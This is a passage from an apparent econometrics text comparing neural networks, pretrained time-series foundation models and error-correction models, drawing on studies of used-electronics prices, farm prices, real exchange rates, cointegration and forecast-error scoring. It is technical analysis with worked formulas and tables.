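Adjustment speeds also differ between countries. A pooled linear model with a single speed estimates a kind of average, which may be wrong for every country. A network can do better if its input window is long enough to show how fast earlier gaps closed, because it can then forecast a quick correction in one country and a slow one in another with the same weights. Econometricians can also let speeds vary in panel versions of the ECM, but they have to specify how.

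In *Deep Learning vs. Statistical Models for Multi-Horizon Price Forecasting of Second-Hand Electronics*, Buczyński, Woźniak and colleagues (2026) forecast the prices of used phones and laptops in Poland. They turned about 11.8 million listings from January 2022 to March 2025 into daily average prices for 357 products and smoothed each series with a 30-day moving average. They then compared four statistical forecasts, including the no-change forecast, with seven pooled networks, each trained on all the products jointly.

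N-BEATS was the most accurate network over long horizons. It passes the window through a stack of blocks. Each block forecasts part of the future, subtracts the part of the past it can account for, and passes the rest to the next block. The table gives average percentage errors over all days up to the horizon.

| Horizon | No-change | Best other statistical model | N-BEATS | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
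| 1 day | 0.72% | 0.73% | 0.72% | 0.72% |
| 30 days | 3.53% | 3.53% | 3.33% | 4.69% |
| 90 days | 5.92% | 5.75% | 4.90% | 9.03% |
| 180 days | 9.42% | 8.99% | 6.78% | 16.24% |
| 365 days | 17.51% | 14.94% | 8.51% | 37.20% |

N-BEATS was no better than the no-change forecast a day ahead, but over a year its error was half as large. Pooling helped some networks less. The LSTM's error over a year was more than twice that of the no-change forecast. TFT, which combines an LSTM with attention, matched the no-change forecast's errors at every horizon, evidently because it had learned to repeat the latest price.

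The one-year result warrants caution. Buczyński and colleagues give July 1, 2024 as the start of their held-out test period, but their data end nine months later, on March 31, 2025, so the 365-day scores cannot come from that period alone. In tuning runs on earlier data, N-BEATS had a much smaller lead at this horizon, with an average error of 26% against 29% for TFT.

The trial also has no version of N-BEATS trained on one product at a time, so it does not isolate the effect of pooling. Used phones mostly lose value as they age, so a network could learn the usual depreciation curve from the 357 products, which would be useful but is not the same as learning mean reversion.

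### Pretraining on unrelated series

Pooling requires similar series, which many forecasters don't have. Foundation models extend pooling to series with nothing obvious in common. Chen and Wang compare three of these models with older methods on GIFT-Eval, using results from July 2026. A model's score is the geometric mean, across 97 tasks, of its loss divided by the loss of the seasonal no-change forecast, so halving the loss on one task offsets doubling it on another.

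| Model | How it learns | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Seasonal no-change | nothing to learn | 1.000 |
| Auto-ARIMA | fitted to the series at hand | 0.912 |
| DeepAR (an LSTM) | trained for the task | 0.853 |
| DLinear (two linear maps) | trained for the task | 0.846 |
| N-BEATS | trained for the task | 0.816 |
| Moirai 2.0 (Salesforce) | pretrained | 0.516 |
| TimesFM 2.5 (Google) | pretrained | 0.490 |
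| Chronos-2 (Amazon) | pretrained | 0.485 |

Most of the improvement over Auto-ARIMA comes with pretraining. N-BEATS scores about 11% lower than Auto-ARIMA (lower is better), while the weakest pretrained model scores 37% lower than N-BEATS. The pretrained models also have newer architectures, which may explain part of their advantage.

The benchmark exaggerates the difference somewhat. When a statistical model exceeds its time limit on a task, GIFT-Eval's rules replace its result with that of the seasonal no-change forecast, and Chen and Wang could not tell from the files where this had happened. Some of the older networks produce a single number, which puts them at a disadvantage under a loss designed for probability forecasts. For point forecasts, *Chronos-2* reports a 30% improvement over the seasonal no-change forecast, which is still large but smaller than the 51% it reports for probability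 forecasts.

The ranking of the top models is less certain and changes quickly. Chronos-2 improves probability forecasts by 47.0% to 55.3% (95% confidence interval), and TimesFM 2.5 by 46.4% to 55.3%. TimesFM 3.0 has since overtaken both. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) sorts results by eight structural features of the series, and TimesFM 3.0 ranks first on at least five of them in every group of tasks. On GIFT-Eval's short-horizon tasks, its errors are up to 8% lower than Chronos-2's.

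GIFT-Eval covers many kinds of series, and Chen and Wang's table has no VECM. A trial on farm prices is closer to the problem an econometrician faces, because the records are short and the prices wander. *The Promise of Time-Series Foundation Models for Agricultural Forecasting* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) compares 17 methods on the monthly prices that American farmers received for corn, soybeans, wheat and cotton from 1997 to 2025. Each method forecast 16 separate years for each crop, month by month, using only that crop's own past prices. The training data started at ten years or more and grew by a year at a time.

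The five pretrained models were the most accurate. Time-MoE had the lowest mean absolute error, at 0.693, and the other four had errors between 0.734 and 0.751. The no-change forecast came sixth, at 0.775. It was more accurate than a seasonal ARIMA model (0.859) and all four networks that Wang and Zhang trained from scratch, whose errors ranged from 0.893 for an LSTM to 1.267 for DeepAR.

Wang and Zhang attribute the failure of the networks trained from scratch to having too few training samples, 120 to 250, for their 50,000 to 500,000 parameters. Time-MoE has 113 million parameters, but its developers had already trained it on more than 300 billion observations from other series.

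The five models have a modest lead over the no-change forecast. Time-MoE's error is 11% lower, and the other four models' errors are 3% to 5% lower. In a standard test of equal accuracy, none beats the no-change forecast at the 5% significance level, although all five clearly beat the networks trained from scratch.

Wang and Zhang also compared the models with forecasts of season-average prices from the US Department of Agriculture. The department takes the futures price for each month and adds the average difference between farm and futures prices over the previous five years, or a trimmed seven-year average for cotton. This in effect imposes a long-run relation between farm and futures prices with a slope of 1. Time-MoE's error was 55% lower than the department's for wheat and 18.5% lower for corn, and TimesFM's was 6.9% lower for soybeans. For cotton, even the best of the 17 methods had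 more than twice the department's error.

Those are the best results out of 17 for each crop, picked afterwards, and they cover only seven years. For wheat, 14 of the 17 methods, including the no-change forecast, beat the department, so much of that 55% reflects how poorly the department's method did in those years. Wang and Zhang suspect that the usual difference between farm and futures prices had shifted. If so, the built-in relation made the department's forecasts worse.

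The test years run from 2009 to 2024, and the pretrained models date from 2024 and 2025, so their training data could have included these prices. To check, Wang and Zhang generated 400 artificial series with similar statistical properties. On these, Chronos-2, Moirai 2 and TimesFM 2.5 took the top three places, which suggests that their skill does not depend on memorized prices. But Chronos-2's root mean squared error was only 1.5% lower than that of exponential smoothing, a simple weighted average of past values. Time-MoE dropped from first place to seventh, which could be due to memorization or to differences between the real and artificial series.

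### The bitter lesson and the short record

Many machine learning researchers would have expected general-purpose networks to win eventually. In *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Rich Sutton (2019) looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". He attributed this to the steadily falling cost of computation. If computing power were fixed, building in human knowledge would be one of the few ways to improve a program. But in slightly more time than a typical research project takes, far more computing power becomes available, and methods that can use it overtake those that rely on their designers' knowledge.

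Sutton's examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. The essay's second recommendation is to build in only methods for discovering structure and let the program find the structure itself. For fuel prices, that means giving a network the two series without building in the long-run relation between them.

The main objection is that computation needs data to work on. A chess program can play as many games against itself as the computer allows, and speech recognition could draw on ever larger collections of recordings. A quarterly economic series gains only four observations a year, however cheap computing becomes. A series that began in 1947 will have 320 observations by the end of 2026, and another year will add 1.25%. For a network trained on that series alone, the growth in computing power that Sutton describes makes little difference.

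*Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (Yu, Maddix and colleagues, 2025) argues that the best design for a fixed amount of data and computing is probably not the best when both keep growing. A forecaster with 320 observations and a deadline this quarter could therefore accept Sutton's history of AI and still sensibly choose an ECM.

Yu and colleagues also show that networks have built-in assumptions of their own. Chronos-Bolt, a successor to Chronos, handles numbers in a way closer to standard statistical practice, and its developers validated the changes on established benchmarks. Yet the original forecast chaotic systems more accurately. Choices such as how many periods to group into a patch affect which patterns a network learns easily, and these choices are harder to inspect than a long-run slope.

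Supporters of networks can reply that the forecaster is no longer limited to one series. Pooling and pretraining let a network learn from any data recorded in a similar form, and the supply of such data keeps growing. Time-MoE's training collection is nearly a billion times as large as the 320 observations above. A developer could also simulate millions of cointegrated pairs, with half-lives from a week to ten years, and train a network to forecast them. The economic assumptions would then be in the simulations instead of the forecasting equation, and someone would still have to decide which half-lives are plausible.

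This reply is stronger for the speed of adjustment than for the long-run relation. A model can learn from other markets how quickly gaps between retail and wholesale prices usually close, but not that Polish stations add about a złoty to the wholesale price of a liter. A foundation model used without retraining has to estimate that markup from its context window, which may contain only two or three completed corrections if it covers a few years and reversion is slow.

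## How much data it takes to learn the speed of reversion

Two or three completed corrections are too few to learn the speed of reversion, even for a model with only two parameters. The clearest evidence comes from exchange rates. *Real Exchange Rate Forecasting and PPP* (Ca' Zorzi, Muck and Rubaszek, 2015) compared a model that estimates the speed from 15 years of monthly data with one that assumes a speed in advance. The assumed speed gave better forecasts, and the paper's formulas show why this can happen even when the assumed speed is wrong.

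### Nine exchange rates

A real exchange rate is an exchange rate adjusted for price levels. If the same goods cost much more in Switzerland than abroad at current exchange rates, the Swiss franc's real exchange rate is high. According to the theory of purchasing power parity, or PPP, such gaps close in the long run. In logarithms, the real exchange rate is

$$y_t = s_t + p_t - p_t^*$$

where $s_t$ is the exchange rate, $p_t$ the home price level and $p_t^*$ the foreign one. Apart from a constant, this is the equilibrium error of an ECM whose long-run weights come from theory. Only the level to which $y_t$ returns and the speed of its return remain unknown.

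Ca’ Zorzi and colleagues used monthly rates from January 1975 to March 2012 for Australia, Canada, the euro area, Japan, Mexico, New Zealand, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. Starting at the end of 1989, they took the latest 180 months, forecast 1 to 60 months ahead, moved the window forward by a month and repeated the exercise. They compared three forecasts:

- The no-change forecast.
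- A return to the window's average with a half-life fixed at five years.
- A return to an estimated level at an estimated speed, both fitted by least squares.

The five-year half-life is calibrated, meaning that it comes from outside the sample. Kenneth Rogoff concluded in 1996 that deviations from PPP take three to five years to halve. He based that estimate on data from before 1990, so it did not draw on the test period. The table gives each model's MSFE divided by that of the no-change forecast, averaged over the nine currencies.

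| Horizon | Half-life fixed at 5 years | Estimated speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.00 | 1.03 |
| 6 months | 0.98 | 1.07 |
| 1 year | 0.97 | 1.09 |
| 2 years | 0.91 | 1.05 |
| 3 years | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| 5 years | 0.77 | 0.92 |

The fixed model beat the no-change forecast for seven of the nine currencies, all but the Australian and Canadian dollars. Its average advantage was 9% at two years and 23% at five. Ca’ Zorzi and colleagues describe the estimated model as considerably worse than the no-change forecast, but on average that is true only at horizons of up to two years. At five years the estimated model beat the no-change forecast by 8%, still well short of the fixed model's 23%.

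The half-life did not have to be exactly five years. At the two-year horizon, a half-life of three years reduced the average error by 8%, and one of ten years by 6%. A half-life of one year increased it by 15%. Overestimating the half-life is safer than underestimating it, because a model with very slow reversion stays close to the no-change forecast.

The 208 five-year forecasts for each currency overlap heavily, and the test period contains only about four separate five-year spans, so the results are less solid than the number of forecasts suggests. In a further 18 currencies, the fixed model beat the no-change forecast for nine, roughly matched it for six and did worse for three. For Portugal, the fixed model's five-year error was more than three times that of the no-change forecast, which a shift in the long-run level would explain.

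Ca’ Zorzi and colleagues also tried a Bayesian compromise that starts from the five-year half-life and updates it with the data. A parameter $\lambda$ controls how far the estimate can move, with zero giving the fixed model and infinity the estimated one. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the errors were almost the same as with full estimation. For the US dollar at two years, the ratio was 1.21 in both cases, against 0.84 for the fixed model. They conclude that it is better to fix the half-life than to use it as a starting point for estimation.

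That conclusion goes too far, because a prior with $\lambda = 0.1$ has almost no influence on the estimate and so is hardly a compromise. It gives $\rho$ a standard deviation of about 0.32, while half-lives from one year to ten correspond to values of $\rho$ between 0.944 and 0.994. Ca’ Zorzi and colleagues varied $\lambda$ continuously at the one-month horizon, and for six of the nine currencies the forecast error rose steadily as the estimate relied more on the data. But the models differ little at one month. At two or five years, a prior tight enough to affect the estimate might forecast as well as the fixed half-life.

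### Splitting the forecast error

Suppose the real exchange rate follows the mean-reverting equation from the start, with level $\mu$, persistence $\rho$ and shocks of variance $\sigma^2$. Someone who knew these values would forecast, from month $T$ for $h$ months ahead,

$$m = \mu + \rho^h (y_T - \mu)$$

Any other forecast $f$ has the error $(y_{T+h} - m) + (m - f)$. The first bracket contains only future shocks, which are unrelated to anything known in month $T$. The average squared error is therefore a sum of two terms:

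$$E(y_{T+h} - f)^2 = \sigma^2\,\frac{1-\rho^{2h}}{1-\rho^2} + E(m-f)^2$$

The first term is unavoidable noise and is the same for every model. The second contains misspecification and estimation error. The long-run variance of $y$ is $V = \sigma^2/(1-\rho^2)$.

The no-change forecast estimates nothing, so its second term is pure misspecification error:

$$(1-\rho^h)^2\,V$$

The fixed model uses a persistence $\rho_0$, which may be wrong, and the average $\bar y$ of the $R$ months in its window. Its distance from the best forecast is

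$$m - f = (\rho^h - \rho_0^h)(y_T - \mu) - (1-\rho_0^h)(\bar y - \mu)$$

The first part comes from the wrong speed and the second from the estimated level. Squaring this and taking averages requires two more quantities, the variance of the window's average and its covariance with the latest value:

$$E(\bar y-\mu)^2 = \frac{V}{R^2}\left(R + 2\sum_{j=1}^{R-1}(R-j)\rho^j\right), \qquad E(y_T-\mu)(\bar y-\mu) = \frac{V}{R}\cdot\frac{1-\rho^R}{1-\rho}$$

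The estimated model has the right form, so it has only estimation error. For a large sample this is approximately

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{R}\left[h^2\rho^{2(h-1)} + \left(\frac{1-\rho^h}{1-\rho}\right)^2\right]$$

where the first term in the bracket comes from the estimated speed and the second from the estimated level.

A true half-life of three years implies a monthly $\rho = 0.5^{1/36} = 0.981$. With 180 monthly observations, a horizon of 24 months and $\sigma^2 = 1$, the formulas give the following errors.

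| Model | Noise | Misspecification | Estimation | MSFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-change | 15.97 | 3.62 | 0 | 19.59 |
| Estimated speed | 15.97 | 0 | 3.41 | 19.38 |
| Fixed at 5 years (wrong) | 15.97 | 0.43 | 1.11 | 17.51 |
| Fixed at 3 years (right) | 15.97 | 0 | 1.51 | 17.47 |

Most of the error is noise. Estimating the speed and level of reversion removes 3.62 of misspecification error but adds 3.41 of estimation error, so it improves on the no-change forecast by only about 1%. Fixing the half-life at the wrong value reduces the error by 11%.

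Knowing the true half-life would improve on the wrong one by only 0.04. The slower speed is wrong, but it also puts less weight on the window's average, which is itself a poor estimate of the long-run level. These two effects nearly cancel. (The 1.11 includes 0.46 that arises because the latest value is part of that average, so the two parts of the error are related.)

The figure for the estimated model is the roughest of the four. The large-sample formula puts the estimated level's contribution at 2.09, while the exact formula for a window's average gives 1.51. Using the exact figure would lower the total to about 18.8, still well above 17.5. The large-sample formula also ignores a bias in the estimated speed. Ca’ Zorzi and colleagues checked their analytical results with simulations and found that assuming a five-year half-life forecasts better than estimating the speed whenever the true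 half-life is longer than a year, and better than the no-change forecast whenever it is shorter than ten years.

More data reduces the problem, but slowly:

| Years of monthly data | No-change | Estimated speed | Fixed at 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 19.59 | 19.38 | 17.51 |
| 30 | 19.59 | 17.67 | 17.02 |
| 60 | 19.59 | 16.82 | 16.73 |

By these formulas, the estimated speed forecasts as well as the wrong fixed one only after about 70 years of data. Collecting data more often would hardly help, because the ratios between the models depend almost entirely on how many half-lives the record and the horizon cover. Fifteen years contain five half-lives whether the forecaster records the exchange rate monthly or daily. Measured in half-lives, Totleben's 913 weeks of Polish gasoline prices, which have a half-life of about eight weeks, are more than twenty times as long as the exchange-rate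 windows.

In the real exchange rates, longer data windows improved the estimated model a lot and the fixed one only a little, as the theory predicts. At the two-year horizon, the median ratio of the estimated model's error to the no-change forecast's error was 1.25 with 10-year windows, 1.08 with 15-year windows and 0.87 with 20-year windows. The fixed model's medians were 0.92, 0.86 and 0.85. These medians leave out Australia, for which the paper prints identical figures for 10 and 20 years, evidently by mistake. The comparison is also rough because a 20-year window that starts in 1975 can't produce forecasts before 1995, yet the paper lists the same no-change errors for all three window lengths.

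### Why estimated reversion is too fast

Least squares also tends to overestimate the speed of reversion. A random walk has no level to return to, but over 15 years its values fall on both sides of their average, and in a regression this looks like reversion. The same thing happens with a series that reverts slowly, so the estimated $\rho$ is too low on average and the half-life too short.

In 1954, Kendall, and separately Marriott and Pope, worked out approximations to this bias. With an estimated level and $R$ observations, it is about

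$$E(\hat\rho) - \rho \approx -\frac{1+3\rho}{R}$$

In the worked case, this bias is −0.022, so the average estimate of $\rho$ is about 0.959 instead of 0.981. That small difference shortens the implied half-life from 36 months to 17, making reversion look about twice as fast as it is. The exact figure is uncertain, since *Bias in the Estimation of the Mean Reversion Parameter* (2009) reports that a similar formula for continuous-time models can be unsatisfactory, depending on the speed of reversion.

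A forecaster who relies on such an estimate will expect corrections too early. This may help explain why the estimated model did worst relative to the no-change forecast at around one year. At that horizon, its forecast changes had an average correlation of −0.06 with the actual changes, compared with 0.23 for the fixed model.

Statisticians disagree about whether to correct the estimate upward. Marcet and Jarocinski (2020) point out that a Bayesian who starts with a flat prior, under which every value of $\rho$ is equally plausible, has no reason to adjust it. The bias is an average over many imaginary samples with the same true $\rho$, but the Bayesian wants to know which values of $\rho$ are plausible given the one sample observed. Those values are centered on the least squares estimate. However, a flat prior is the wrong starting point for a forecaster who has good reason to expect a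 half-life of several years.

Leaving reversion out of the model can also make forecasts worse. Malla and Hu (2026), in *Do stationarity transformations improve time series forecasts?*, simulated series of 220 weekly values with $\rho$ between 0.90 and 0.99 and forecast them with four statistical methods and one based on decision trees. Converting the series to changes before fitting, which discards the level, raised the average scaled error from 2.25 to 2.45. These values of $\rho$ give half-lives of about 7 to 69 weeks, so most of the series completed many more corrections than an exchange rate does in 15 years.

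### From two parameters to thousands

If two parameters are too many for 180 observations, a network with thousands should do much worse, but this is an inference because the formulas above apply only to a simple linear model. That model's one-step-ahead estimation error is $2\sigma^2/R$, or $\sigma^2/R$ per parameter, where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. At the same rate, the LSTM with 4,707 parameters and 180 observations would have an estimation error 26 times the noise variance. No sensibly trained network does that badly, because safeguards such as early stopping limit the error.

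With a half-life of three years, the formulas put the no-change forecast's misspecification error one month ahead at only 1% of the noise variance. A network gains from reversion at this horizon only if its own excess error is smaller than that.

Berger (2025), in *Deep Learning and Econometric Time Series Analysis*, tested how well networks learn a simple autoregressive pattern from a record of realistic length. The simulated series imitated daily financial returns, with an autoregressive coefficient of 0.8, a small moving-average term, and time-varying volatility. Berger trained and validated each network on 1,024 observations and tested it on another 256. The study compared LSTMs, gated recurrent units (GRUs, a simpler variant of the LSTM) and plain recurrent networks, which have a hidden state but no gates. The networks had one to four layers, with 5 to 100 units per layer.

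The plain network was the most accurate. With one layer of 50 units, its root mean squared error on the test data was 0.253, against 0.307 for the best-balanced LSTM and 0.310 for the best-balanced GRU. The errors of the LSTM and the GRU were still correlated over time, so these networks had missed some of the predictable pattern. Extra layers improved the fit to the training data but not the forecasts. The plain network was also the most accurate in every variation, including those with coefficients from 0.2 to 0.9.

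The result is hard to interpret because Berger did not score a no-change forecast or a fitted linear model on the simulated series. With these settings, a no-change forecast should have a root mean squared error about 5% above the noise level. The LSTM's error was 21% above the plain network's, so if the plain network's error was close to the noise level, the LSTM was also less accurate than a no-change forecast.

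The simulations also provide little evidence about slow reversion. A coefficient of 0.8 implies a half-life of about three days, and 0.9 about seven, so the training record covers at least 150 half-lives. If gated networks have trouble under these conditions, they would presumably have more trouble with a record of only five half-lives, but Berger did not test that.

### Learning curves

*Global Models for Time Series Forecasting* (2020) includes the linear benchmark. It describes simulations of a process in which each value depends linearly on the previous three. The records ranged from 18 to 1,800 observations, with 1,000 simulated datasets for each setting, and the forecasts covered the next three periods.

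With 1,800 observations, a linear model with the correct three lags had an average percentage error of 17.47. A linear model with ten lags, seven of them useless, was only 0.5% worse. A recurrent network built from LSTM cells was still 3.3% worse than the three-lag model, and a feed-forward network, which has no memory from one step to the next, was 9.4% worse. Even with this much data, the networks' flexibility increased the error more than the seven useless linear coefficients did.

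Short records penalize extra coefficients in linear models too. With 18 observations per series, models fitted to each series separately had errors of 18.79 with two lags, 19.53 with three and 32.92 with ten. The two-lag model has the wrong form, but it beat the correct one because it has less to estimate. This is the exchange-rate result again in a different setting. (A recurrent network trained on 100 such series jointly reached 18.12, thanks to pooling.)

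An excess error of 3.3% is larger than the gain that slow reversion offers at short horizons. With the three-year half-life from the worked case, knowing the process exactly would reduce the typical error three months ahead by only about 1.4% compared with the no-change forecast. The gain is larger at longer horizons. The experiment tests simple linear patterns in general, so it shows how large a network's estimation error can be but doesn't measure how well networks learn long half-lives.

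When the true process is nonlinear, neural networks can forecast better than linear models, but they don't always. *Global Models for Time Series Forecasting* also covers series that switch between linear equations when they cross a threshold, much like the grain prices that converge only once the gap exceeds the shipping cost. With a single series of 6,000 observations, the feed-forward network came within 1.3% of the correct threshold model, while a linear model was 3.3% behind. The recurrent network was 14% behind, although it can represent a threshold just as the feed-forward network can.

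On real data, flexible methods seem to catch up earlier. In *Machine Learning vs Statistical Methods for Time Series Forecasting*, Cerqueira, Torgo and Soares (2019) refitted ten methods to 90 series from fields such as health care, physics and economics as each series grew from 18 to 1,000 observations. For forecasts one step ahead, the statistical methods were more accurate up to about 144 observations, and the machine learning methods were more accurate after that. For forecasts 18 steps ahead, the two groups ended up roughly equal, and ARIMA had the best average rank. None of the machine learning methods was a neural network, and many of the series may have had patterns that are easier to learn than slow reversion, so these results don't show that an economist with more than 144 observations can safely switch to an LSTM.

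### Training on simulated series

All of these networks had to learn their weights from the records they were forecasting, or from similar ones. Montero-Manso and Scharth (2026), in *The Simulacrum*, instead trained networks on simulated series. They drew the coefficients of a five-lag linear process at random, simulated a series of 12 to 64 observations, and trained a network to recover the coefficients from the series. A computer can generate as many examples as needed, so the number of weights no longer has to be small relative to the length of a real record.

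On a million new simulated series, the network's mean squared error for the first coefficient was 0.040, compared with 0.053 for exact maximum likelihood, the best of the standard methods, and 0.111 for least squares. For the third coefficient, the network's error was about half that of maximum likelihood. These series were far shorter than the 180 months of exchange rates, so having many weights does not by itself prevent a network from producing good estimates from short records.

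The same approach can reduce small-sample bias. Montero-Manso and Scharth simulated many series with the same coefficients, averaged the network's estimates over them, and added a penalty for the distance between this average and the true value. For the first coefficient, the squared bias fell to 0.0005, about a tenth of that of maximum likelihood, but the mean squared error was slightly higher, at 0.044 instead of 0.040. In the exchange-rate example too, the best forecast kept some bias, since the five-year half-life was deliberately slow.

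The network had an advantage in these tests because the test series came from the same distribution as the training series. It had in effect learned which coefficients were common, which maximum likelihood did not take into account. Maximum likelihood was still more accurate for some coefficient values, and in related experiments with exponential smoothing the network's advantage shrank as the series got longer. But on the 1,001 real series of the M1 forecasting competition, a network trained only on simulated exponential smoothing processes had an average percentage error of 17.3%, against 18.6% for exponential smoothing models fitted by maximum likelihood.

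Using this method for exchange rates would require different simulations. Montero-Manso and Scharth drew the partial autocorrelations, which determine the coefficients, evenly between −1 and 1. With a single lag, fewer than 1% of the simulated series would have a half-life of 36 periods or more. Because slow reversion would be so rare in the training data, a network trained on these series would tend to overestimate the speed of reversion. Simulating half-lives mostly between three and five years would avoid that, but it would mean relying on Rogoff's estimate again.

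## At which horizons the long-run relation improves a forecast

As a share of total error, the long-run relation improves a forecast most at intermediate horizons. At very short and very long horizons it helps little, even if the forecaster knows the speed of reversion exactly. One step ahead, most of the gap is still open, so there has been little reversion to predict. Far ahead, the gap has closed, but both prices have moved a long way together, and the long-run relation does not help to forecast that shared movement. The older literature seems to disagree about this, mainly because econometricians compared different models and scored different things.

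### Two prices at 1, 5 and 20 steps

Let the wholesale price $x_t$ be a random walk, and let the retail price $y_t$ equal the wholesale price plus a gap $z_t$ that shrinks by a fifth each period:

$$x_t = x_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t, \qquad y_t = x_t + z_t, \qquad z_t = 0.8\,z_{t-1} + u_t$$

Both shocks have variance 1 and are independent of each other. In period $T$, the ECM's forecast of the retail price $h$ steps ahead is $x_T + 0.8^h z_T$, and the no-change forecast is $x_T + z_T$. The two forecasts differ by

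$$(1 - 0.8^h)\,z_T$$

which is today's gap times the share of it that should have closed by then. With known coefficients, the mean squared errors are

$$\text{ECM: } h + V(1-0.8^{2h}), \qquad \text{no-change: } h + 2V(1-0.8^h)$$

where $V = 1/(1-0.8^2) = 2.78$ is the variance of the gap. The term $h$ comes from the wholesale shocks, which accumulate in both forecasts. The table also includes the best possible forecast from past retail prices alone.

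| Steps ahead | Share of gap closed | ECM | Past retail prices only | No-change | ECM's advantage over no-change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 2.00 | 2.09 | 2.11 | 5% |
| 5 | 67% | 7.48 | 8.49 | 8.74 | 14% |
| 20 | 99% | 22.78 | 24.95 | 25.49 | 11% |
| 100 | 100% | 102.78 | 105.00 | 105.56 | 3% |

The percentage advantage peaks at about 15% seven or eight steps ahead. The absolute advantage rises toward 2.78 and stays there, but the total error keeps growing by about 1 per step, so the percentage falls. For the real exchange rates in the previous section, the gain was still growing at five years, because a real exchange rate is itself a gap and contains no shared trend.

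These figures are averages over all gaps. If today's gap is zero, the ECM and the no-change forecast are identical at every horizon. If the gap is twice its typical size, the ECM's advantage is 18% at one step and 40% at five steps.

### Why Engle and Yoo found a gain at long horizons

Engle and Yoo (1987), in *Forecasting and testing in co-integrated systems*, simulated two cointegrated series and compared forecasts from an ECM and an unrestricted VAR in levels. The ECM was more accurate from six steps ahead onward. They thought this made sense because the restriction the ECM imposes concerns the long run. Other simulations gave similar results, and many econometricians concluded that cointegration mainly helps long-horizon forecasts.

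Christoffersen and Diebold (1997), in *Cointegration and Long-Horizon Forecasting*, pointed out a problem with this reasoning. The long-horizon forecast of the gap is its average, whatever the gap is today, so today's gap can't contain much information about the distant future. They proved that the ratio of the total squared error from forecasting each series separately to that from the correct joint model approaches 1 as the horizon grows.

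In their worked example, the entire gap is expected to close in one step, so the joint model's advantage is largest at the first step. With equal shock variances, the total error of the separate forecasts, calculated from their formulas, is 21% higher than the joint model's at one step, 6% higher at five steps and 1.5% higher at twenty.

The two results are compatible because Engle and Yoo's ECM, unlike the VAR in levels, imposes both the long-run relation and a unit root. The unit root means that the shared trend never reverts. The VAR instead estimates the trend's persistence by least squares, which tends to underestimate it in short samples. With 100 observations and a true persistence of 1, the average estimate is roughly 0.96 by Kendall's approximation. A model with that value forecasts that a price will return more than halfway to its sample average within twenty steps.

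Christoffersen and Diebold checked this explanation with 4,000 simulated samples of 100 observations. The VAR in levels did increasingly worse than the cointegrated model as the horizon grew. A VAR in changes, which imposes unit roots but ignores the long-run relation, forecast just as well as the cointegrated model at long horizons. They found the same pattern in other researchers' simulations of four series with two long-run relations. In those simulations, imposing one extra unit root did no harm at any horizon, and imposing two, which turns the model into a VAR in changes, did no harm at long horizons.

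### Scoring the gap between the forecasts

The gain at long horizons reappears if the score includes the gap between the series. Subtracting the wholesale price from the retail price cancels the shared trend, which accounts for most of the error at long horizons. In the two-price system above, the ECM's squared error for the gap is $(1+0.8^h)/2$ times that of the no-change forecast, or 0.90 times at one step, 0.66 at five and 0.51 at twenty.

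Christoffersen and Diebold proposed a score that adds the squared error for the gap to the squared error for the trend's period-to-period changes. In their example, the separate forecasts do 31% worse than the joint model on this score at every horizon. Computing the score requires knowing the weights of the long-run relation, which they consider reasonable where theory supplies them.

They also showed that separate forecasts of cointegrated series do not drift apart, contrary to a common belief. Each forecast starts from the latest actual price, and those prices are close together, so the error in the implied gap stays bounded however far ahead the forecasts go. This applies to point forecasts, but prices simulated from two separate models with independent shocks still drift apart.

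Two forecasters can rank differently depending on what is scored. Suppose forecaster A puts both the retail and wholesale prices 3 too high, while forecaster B puts the retail price 1 too high and the wholesale price 1 too low. B has the smaller squared error for each price, 1 against 9, but A gets the gap between the prices exactly right and B misses it by 2. Scoring changes instead of levels can also reverse the ranking. If A's retail forecast is 3 too high in both week four and week five, A gets the change between those weeks exactly right. If B's is 1 too high in week four and 1 too low in week five, B misses the change by 2.

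Clements and Hendry (1993), in *On the limitations of comparing mean squared forecast errors*, showed that, in general, rewriting a linear model in changes instead of levels can alter its rank by mean squared forecast error (MSFE), even though its forecasts stay the same. One step ahead, the choice makes no difference, because the latest price is known and drops out of the error. At longer horizons, the error in a change also depends on how the errors at neighboring steps are related.

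Their alternative puts the errors at all steps up to the horizon in one list, averages the products of every pair across forecast dates into a matrix, and takes the determinant. The determinant is the same whether the forecasts are expressed as levels, changes or gaps. However, two series over twenty steps give a 40 × 40 matrix, whose determinant is zero unless the test includes at least 40 forecast dates. A published reply, *Correspondence On the Selection of Error Measures for Comparisons Among Forecasting Methods*, objected that invariance is only one of several criteria for a good measure. Hendry (2008), in *The Econometrics of Macroeconomic Forecasting*, also accepts that the case for invariance is not compelling.

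A fuel retailer whose profit depends on the margin has good reason to score forecasts on the gap, while a driver budgeting for fuel has good reason to score them on the price. It seems better to choose the score that fits the decision and report that choice than to look for one that ranks models the same way for everyone.

Clements and Hendry (1995), in *Forecasting in Cointegration Systems*, applied the argument to models with long-run relations and found that the value of these relations is more visible in forecasts of the gap than in forecasts of growth rates. Clements (2016), in *Long-run restrictions and survey forecasts of output, consumption and investment*, tested this on the median forecasts of US professional forecasters in surveys from 1990 to 2012. Clements adjusted the year-ahead forecasts just enough to satisfy a long-run relation between consumption and output, or between investment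 and output.

The adjustment made no statistically significant difference to the accuracy of the growth forecasts. It significantly improved forecasts of the gap between consumption and output, but significantly worsened those of the gap between investment and output. The data only weakly supported a long-run relation between investment and output. Once the sample included the 2000s, a test could no longer rule out that their ratio drifts without returning to a stable mean. Measuring the accuracy of the gap forecasts therefore also shows the damage from imposing a doubtful relation, which a test on growth rates would have missed.

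### Wind power, stock volatility and the American economy

Long-run relations can help at very short horizons when data are scarce. In an early test, *On cointegration for modeling and forecasting wind power production* (Ziel and Arsova, 2020) forecasts output in six German regions over the next two hours, in 15-minute steps. It estimates each model on one to 32 days of data and varies the number of long-run relations from zero, which gives a VAR in changes, to six, which gives a VAR in levels. The table shows how much lower the best model's mean squared error was than those of the best VAR in changes and the best VAR in levels.

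| Days of data | Long-run relations in best model | Advantage over VAR in changes | Advantage over VAR in levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 62% |
| 2 | 3 | 16% | 15% |
| 4 | 4 | 24% | 6% |
| 8 | 3 | 29% | 1% |
| 16 | 6 | 36% | 0% |
| 32 | 6 | 36% | 0% |

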